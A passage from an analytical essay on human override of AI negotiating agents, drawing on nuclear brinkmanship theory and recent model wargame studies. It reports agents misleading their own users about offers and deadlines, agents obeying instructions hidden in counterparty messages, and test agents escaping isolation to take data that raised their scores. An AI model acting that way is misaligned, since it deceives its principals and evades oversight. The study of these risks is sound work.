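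Allen and Levin would let a president abort a mission "in case of accident or reconciliation". For a reconciliation, the two governments would have to negotiate while the missiles were in flight. They would have less than half an hour to reach an agreement, and each would have reason to wait for the other to concede. Allen and Levin do not consider how the power to abort would affect that bargaining.

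This objection mattered less for missiles than it does for a purchasing agent, probably for several reasons. Governments mostly threaten to use nuclear missiles in retaliation, when there is nothing left to bargain over. A government that destroys one of its missiles can still attack with the others. Stopping a missile also costs more than recalling a bomber, which can land, refuel and take off again. In Dutta's model, the missile's owner has a higher revoking cost. That makes the enemy less confident that the owner will back down, but it also gives the owner a reason to hesitate when it should abort.

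### Whether leaders really lose control

The round-by-round calculation assumed a 2% risk of disaster, with no explanation of where that risk came from. In Schelling's theory, at least part of it must lie outside the leaders' control. But in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling insisted that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen becomes dangerous when somebody decides how to respond to it, and the decision is most dangerous when each side believes that it must strike first or lose its weapons. In 1983, as Allen and Levin recount, such a decision fell to Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflecting off high clouds for American missiles. He judged that the warning was false and overruled it.

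If war always requires a decision, there may be no risk to manipulate. The political theorist Robert Powell argued along these lines, as Pauly and McDermott explain. When both sides have forces that can survive an attack, each further step is a choice, and a rational leader will never take the last one. In the worked example, r would then be 0, so neither side would lose anything by staying in or have a reason to quit.

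The historian Marc Trachtenberg challenged the best-known case of leaders losing control, the outbreak of the First World War. Jacques Hymans summarises Trachtenberg's argument in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Pauly and McDermott's article. Trachtenberg found little evidence for the belief, held by many strategists, that military timetables had overwhelmed the statesmen of 1914. He argued that the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, stopped trying to prevent the war after weeks of exhausting negotiation, and called this "an abdication of control" rather than a loss of it. Other historians and political scientists dispute his interpretation. If he is right, the danger in July 1914 came from a leader who still had a way out but stopped trying to use it.

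Pauly and McDermott try to defend brinkmanship by locating the element of chance in leaders' own decisions. Leaders keep the power to decide, they argue, but nobody can reliably predict what a frightened, angry or humiliated person will decide. They describe three sources of risk. An accident may provoke a leader into overreacting, or a leader may lose self-control. A subordinate may also act without permission, as in the shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba, and leave leaders on both sides to guess what it meant and choose a response. An opponent who fears an irrational decision has a reason to back down, even if every weapon is under perfect control.

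If they are right, a recall system would remove less of the risk than its designers might hope. Suppose that 1.5 points of the 2% risk come from equipment and disobedient subordinates, and 0.5 points from the leaders' tempers. A perfect recall system would leave only the 0.5 points. The other side would then stay in whenever it saw more than about a 4.5% chance of winning in the next round, compared with 18% before. If the whole 2% came from the leaders' tempers, the system might change nothing, because under Frankel's rules the person who ordered the launch in anger would also decide whether to abort it. At best, twenty minutes would be long enough for that person to calm down. The argument is about human leaders, and language models in simulated nuclear crises may behave differently.

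Pauly and McDermott's account fits what is known about how people behave under stress, but it is hard to test. Their evidence comes mostly from a reinterpretation of Schelling and from experimental psychology, and no experiment can put people under the pressure of a real nuclear crisis. Every crisis between nuclear powers so far has ended without a nuclear war, but that could be because leaders stayed in control of themselves or because they were lucky.

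The other contributors to the discussion by Hymans and colleagues doubted that Schelling's theory was worth rescuing. Marika Landau-Wells thought his psychology was too weak to build on. Joshua Rovner suggested that threats which leave something to chance may be "inconsequential", neither winning concessions nor causing escalation. Pauly and McDermott replied that the net effect is still unclear. If Rovner is right, a government loses very little in a nuclear crisis by having a visible way to call off its forces, because its threats would have had little effect anyway.

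Janice Gross Stein pointed to the war in Ukraine, where the United States neither matched Russia's nuclear threats nor gave in to them, but warned that it would respond severely with conventional weapons if Russia used a tactical (smaller, battlefield) nuclear weapon. A calm leader might choose to carry out such a threat, so it doesn't depend on accidents or on anyone's temper. Pauly and McDermott conceded that Schelling had never advised leaders to advertise their "disciplined pragmatism", and that doing so seemed to have brought some stability. They wrote that pragmatists are perhaps better at playing chicken, or at avoiding it, than people think.

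## AI negotiators: simulated crises and public promises of human control

A government in a nuclear crisis has to judge how the other side's leaders will behave. If an AI system were bargaining for the other side, the government would have to judge both the system and the people who could overrule it.

AI safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, which means that they accept correction from the people responsible for them, including an order to shut down. Some researchers also hope that AI systems will be better than people at making binding agreements, because others may be able to inspect how they reach decisions. These goals conflict because if an AI's owner can overrule its promises, nobody has a reason to trust those promises more than they trust the owner. The AI's threats become less credible for the same reason. If an AI would keep a promise 99% of the time but its owner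 would overrule it one time in five, the other side can rely on the promise only about 79% of the time.

One answer is to bind the owner, rather than the AI, with an enforceable contract. The owner can then leave the details to an AI that obeys every order, because the AI's obedience no longer puts the agreement in doubt. This works better for promises than for threats, because a court will enforce a contract to pay for goods but no court will make a government carry out a threat to start a war.

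Another answer is a "treaty AI" that enforces an agreement between two parties. It couldn't accept correction from either party, because that party could then cancel the treaty. An AI that nobody can correct would be dangerous, so it might answer to a court instead. A slow and expensive court would be acceptable if it seldom had to intervene. But the parties would have to agree on who appoints the court and who can overrule it.

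### Bargaining between programs

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, has examined what happens when AI agents can commit themselves in ways people can't. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who dispute a resource. Each can first commit itself to limits on how it will bargain. Bargaining starts when each knows the other's "program", the procedure that determines its demands and what it will do if the talks fail. If Alice locks in a demand for 50% and Bob locks in one for 70%, the talks fail and each does what its program prescribes, which could mean leaving the resource alone or fighting over it.

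In DiGiovanni's example program, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept, and otherwise insists on at least half. An agent with a perfect concession-only override would be an ideal target, because its controllers would accept almost any terms to avoid a crash. But Alice would need a proof about the controllers as well as the software, and nobody can prove how a person will behave. DiGiovanni's model leaves this problem out. It assumes that all commitments are fully credible, and it doesn't represent strategic choices by the people who develop the agents.

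The model includes a defence that controllers could copy. Suppose Alice fears that Bob will commit to a high demand before she is ready to commit. Bob gains from this only if Alice learns of his commitment and adjusts to it, so she can close the channel through which she would learn. Controllers could refuse to receive messages from the counterparty, which would have much the same effect as closing the override window early. DiGiovanni warns that Bob might do the same, and then each could commit to a demand that the other will never accept.

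Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, also for the Center on Long-Term Risk, doubts that agents will find it easy to verify each other's commitments. If advanced systems resemble today's, they may be about as hard to interpret as human brains, though early discussions of AI safety often imagined agents reading each other's source code. Even an agent that redesigned itself to be easy to read could first have secretly changed something in its surroundings. A human override is part of those surroundings, so a supplier could read every line of a purchasing agent's code without learning that a manager has an override button on his desk.

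Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a concession-only override on an AI negotiator. DiGiovanni mentions something related, a "conditional renegotiation wrapper", an outer layer of software separate from an agent's original commitments. It could let the agent soften its demands when they clash with the other side's, perhaps only if the other side softened too. But software would make that decision, not a frightened manager. In practice, a concession-only override is more likely to come about by accident, when a company gives an agent strict orders and then adds a single emergency button.

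### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how AI systems bargain under threat by having language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

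On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action didn't have to match, so a model could announce restraint while attacking. Both sides acted simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only a description of each option. Territory shifted towards whichever side acted more aggressively, and a large enough gain ended the game.

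No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of all actions. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When a model took a nuclear-level action, its rival de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

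If an AI negotiator behaved like this, any concession would have to come from the people in charge of it. A counterparty that noticed would have good reason to pressure those people instead of arguing with the agent.

### How GPT-5.2's restraint backfired

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its rivals came to believe its signals and concluded that it wouldn't hit back. Payne writes in a summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), that they could safely escalate further than GPT-5.2 would follow. It lost all four of these games against other models, despite having the larger nuclear force. In one of them, it noted that its rival might interpret restraint as weakness, but it didn't change its approach.

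GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900, which is beyond an explicit threat of a strategic nuclear strike.

GPT-5.2's rivals did not anticipate the change. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. On the last turn of another game, Gemini predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 ordered nuclear strikes on military targets. The simulation's rule for random accidents then escalated the strikes to all-out nuclear war.

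The rivals made the same mistake as a counterparty that expects too much of an override. GPT-5.2 had held back so often that they predicted it would do so again, but the deadline had given it a reason not to. Controllers who have called their agent off in ten minor disputes could mislead a counterparty in the same way if they would behave differently in a major one.

The evidence that deadlines had an effect is suggestive but limited. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games, all of them with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, six wins would all fall in the deadline games about 3% of the time. Payne also points out that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so another feature of those scenarios could explain the change. Three of GPT-5.2's four losses without a deadline were to the same opponent, Claude.

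No human controller took part in the experiment, so nobody could order a model to concede, and no model had to respond to learning that someone could overrule its rival. GPT-5.2 was itself a soft agent, whereas a concession-only override combines a tough agent with controllers who may be soft. The experiment therefore doesn't test an override, though it supports the general idea that a predictable retreat invites pressure.

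Payne mentions more direct evidence about human control. Experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. If so, a visible human override should make such threats less credible. But this research used surveys of people, and an AI counterparty might judge a threat differently.

Researchers could test the override by repeating Payne's games and telling one model that people can order its rival to choose one of the eight concessions. They could vary how often the order gets through, and compare how far the model escalates when people can intervene and when they can't. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

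### Whether the rules of the game caused the escalation

Later work casts doubt on whether Payne's models were stubborn by nature. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear powers through a border crisis. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They found ways out of the crisis, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game led to nuclear strikes. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and can't say which differences from Payne's design mattered.

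Payne's scoring may also have discouraged concessions. Giving way in chicken at least avoids the crash, but in Payne's games a model that conceded moved closer to defeat, with no guarantee of anything in return. An AI negotiator with a reason to value a peaceful loss might concede more readily than these models did.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) supports the idea that framing matters. In its simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion, including the model that was otherwise the least aggressive. Language might also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English, and investigates whether the cultural associations of other languages could make models more restrained.

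In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and seldom publish their private doubts. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models are evidence about models, not about human leaders. This is a serious objection to using such games to predict human wars, but it matters less for predicting how AI negotiators would behave.

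Other simulations most often resulted in stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining, according to *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. All of Payne's games, by contrast, produced a winner. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions his accident rule, which could make an action more aggressive but never less. That rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars in his games.

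The effect of a known end point has better support. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a simple game in which each side either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. Each version had 80 games.

| What the models knew or could do | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| They didn't know how long the game would last | 65% |
| They knew it would last exactly ten periods | 100% |
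| They didn't know its length, but could exchange public messages | 42.5% |

The second version differed from the first only in what the models knew about how long it would last, so this is a cleaner comparison than Payne's. But the models attacked after fewer than two peaceful periods on average, often reasoning that cooperation was bound to break down before the end, whereas GPT-5.2's attacks were last-minute gambles. The payoffs were also those of a prisoner's dilemma rather than chicken, because the worst outcome was doing nothing while the other side attacked.

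### Agents that bargain for a user

Language models can be too accommodating in commercial bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that they tended to make generous offers that the other side was likely to accept, and warned that agents that concede too readily risk being exploited. A firm that gives such an agent a human override that can only make concessions would be adding a second way to give in.

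*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a test of human control over a negotiating agent. It covered 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, such as selling a used car. In some, the agent had only a written description of its user's preferences. In others, it could consult a user, played by another model, whose consent it needed to complete a deal. This user could refuse terms that the agent had accepted, which is the opposite of the power to back down, but couldn't make the other side's agent accept anything.

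The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it returned when the user took a full part in a conversation at the start and was passive afterwards. The agents therefore seem to have gained mainly from what their users told them, rather than from the users' power to refuse. Schelling's negotiators, by contrast, did better when they couldn't agree to more on their own. The counterparty couldn't see the conversations between user and agent, so the experiment doesn't show how it would respond to knowing what the user could do.

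The experiment does reveal a practical problem for any override, because the agent misled or improperly pressured its own user in 14.3% of the games with a user. One agent told its user that an offer was $52 when it was $48. Another gave its user two minutes to object before it finalised a deal, although the game had no time limit. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, one model asked its user in 27% of episodes to approve an amount that the counterparty hadn't offered, though no other model did so in more than 7%. Controllers who rely on an agent's reports could call it off when there is no danger, or fail to call it off when there is.

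### Microsoft's promise to keep models under control

While researchers study these agents, companies have been promising the public that people will stay in control of them. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the code, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must treat any violation of the rules as a failure. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said in an interview that the company would take comments for six weeks and then use the code to train its models (The Indian Express, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*).

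The reason for the promise is safety, not bargaining. Hindustan Times' *'Never resist correction, shutdown'* reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took information that raised their test scores. Suleyman called it "a warning shot". A weaker position in some negotiations may seem minor compared with the harm an agent could do if nobody could stop it.

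The code would still affect what a counterparty expects. Suppose people send the order in time in 95% of cases. If the agent obeys nine orders out of ten, the override's reliability, q, is about 0.86, and in the standard chicken example the counterparty gives way. If the agent always obeys, q rises to 0.95 and the counterparty holds. Greater obedience therefore lowers the controllers' average payoff from 10 to −4.5. If people sent the order in time in only 80% of cases, the counterparty would give way even if the agent always obeyed.

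Under Microsoft's code, people can correct a model by telling it to be tougher or softer, so their override isn't limited to making concessions. Being able to make the model tougher doesn't help them in ordinary chicken, but it might in other disputes. Shutdown only stops the agent, and whether that amounts to a concession depends on what happens afterward.

| Worked example | What happens if people shut the agent down | Result |
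|---|---|---|
| A driverless car is approaching a pedestrian | The car brakes and the pedestrian crosses first | Concession |
| An agent is bidding against a rival for a building | The rival wins the auction | Concession |
| An agent is withholding payment for faulty goods | The money stays where it is | The pressure continues |
| An agent is negotiating to prevent a strike at midnight | Nobody makes an offer and the strike begins | Crash |

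Shutting down an agent is a concession if its threat depends on its continuing to act. A car on a collision course, for example, can't be stopped without giving way. If the agent's side wins by doing nothing, as with the withheld payment, the counterparty gains nothing by provoking a shutdown. If a shutdown would bring on the disaster, as with the strike, the counterparty might prefer to keep the agent running. Firms could therefore protect themselves by deciding in advance what a shutdown leaves in place. A purchasing firm might arrange for its last offer to stay open for a week, so that stopping the agent wouldn't mean accepting the supplier's terms.

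When a shutdown is a concession, a counterparty could exploit the promise of human control in two ways. It could hold out and wait for nervous people to intervene, as in the single confrontation, or it could prompt them to intervene, for instance by complaining that the agent is malfunctioning. A company that had just promised to keep its models under control might find such a complaint hard to ignore. There are no reported cases of either tactic against an AI negotiator, and the second could backfire if the company investigated and found the complaint false.

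A counterparty might also try to order the agent to back down. An agent that has learned never to resist correction needs a reliable way to tell who is correcting it. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, agents followed instructions hidden in the counterparty's messages in 5% to 57% of the episodes that included them, depending on the model. A supplier could hide a fake message from the manager telling the agent to accept. General Power similarly feared that an adversary could send the destruct signals for missiles.

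### Keeping the conditions secret

A company could announce that people can stop its agent but keep secret who can do so, how quickly they can act and what would make them do it. The counterparty would then have to guess the override's reliability, q. Suppose it thinks q is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.75. The average, 0.87, is below the threshold of 0.9 in the standard example, so the counterparty gives way. If q is really 0.99, the controllers' average payoff is 10, compared with −0.9 if the counterparty had known q.

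The agent itself could reveal the conditions under which people would intervene. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* reports that 16 of 17 models revealed their user's limit to the counterparty more often than they broke it. Disclosure rates ranged from 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. The safest course is not to tell the agent the conditions. But then it couldn't warn people that they might soon need to intervene, so they would have to watch the negotiation more closely.

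Secrecy also makes it harder to hold the company accountable. After a crash, the company could claim its rules hadn't called for an intervention, and nobody outside could check. Before a crash, customers and bystanders couldn't tell whether the override was any good. A company could show its rules to a regulator in confidence, or publish them after a few years, but the people at risk would still have to trust someone else's judgement in the meantime. Secrecy could also cause a crash if it leads the counterparty to rely too heavily on the override.

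AI could make confidential inspection easier. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that a system could become more trustworthy by committing to erase private information that others reveal to it. An AI inspector could examine the override, report only whether it met a required standard, and delete everything else. But if the inspector's owners could order it to keep the information, companies would have to trust those owners, which is the original problem with corrigible AI.

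### Requiring a third party's consent

A company could instead require an outside arbitrator's agreement before its own people can call the agent off. Suppose the controllers would get their order through 95% of the time, and the arbitrator would approve it 80% of the time. That reduces q to 0.76, and the counterparty in the standard example gives way. If the counterparty holds by mistake, though, the chance of a crash is 24% instead of 5%.

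But it isn't clear why an arbitrator would ever refuse. By the time the controllers ask, the counterparty has already held, so refusing means a crash. An arbitrator with no share in the prize has nothing to gain from a crash and would probably approve every request, leaving q at 0.95. To strengthen the controllers' position, the arbitrator has to be hard to reach or follow a rule that sometimes requires refusal even when it will lead to a crash. Few regulators would want to defend such a rule after an accident.

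The arrangement makes more sense in disputes over money. An arbitrator could in good conscience refuse to approve terms much worse than a court would award if the only result would be a lost sale. The supplier would then have less reason to raise its demands.

An arbitrator also takes time. If a decision takes ten minutes, it will come too late for a car that is three seconds from a pedestrian. Even in the contract dispute from the war of attrition, where each side lost 1 a day over a prize worth 10, waiting a week for a decision would cost each side 7. If the company let its people skip the arbitrator in an emergency, the counterparty would have a reason to create an emergency.

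Unlike under secrecy, the rules can be public, but accountability still suffers. If the arbitrator refuses to approve a shutdown and there is a crash, the company can blame the arbitrator, who can blame the company for building the agent. The arrangement could also conflict with a promise like Microsoft's, because a model that ignored its owner's shutdown order until an arbitrator approved it would be resisting shutdown. The company would have to restrict its people instead. For example, the arbitrator could hold one of two keys needed to send the order, and the model would obey any order that carried both.

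An arbitrator with power over both sides' agents could do better by ordering both to retreat if neither backed down. In the standard example, each side would then get 5 and there would be no crash. A side that already expected to win 10 by waiting for the other side's controllers to back down would have no reason to join. The two sides would therefore need to agree on the arbitrator before either knew who would have the advantage, or a regulator would have to require one.

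Leskelä considers whether an AI system could act as a third party between other AI systems. In this proposal, several agents would jointly build a much more capable system that checks whether their commitments are genuine but doesn't punish anyone for breaking them. Building it together would make it hard for any one of them to bias it secretly. The system would be expensive and would have to grow as the agents became more capable, so it would be worth having only if the benefits of the agreements it made possible exceeded its cost. It could work faster than a human court, but people would still want to be able to correct its mistakes, and whoever had that power could also release the controllers from its rulings.
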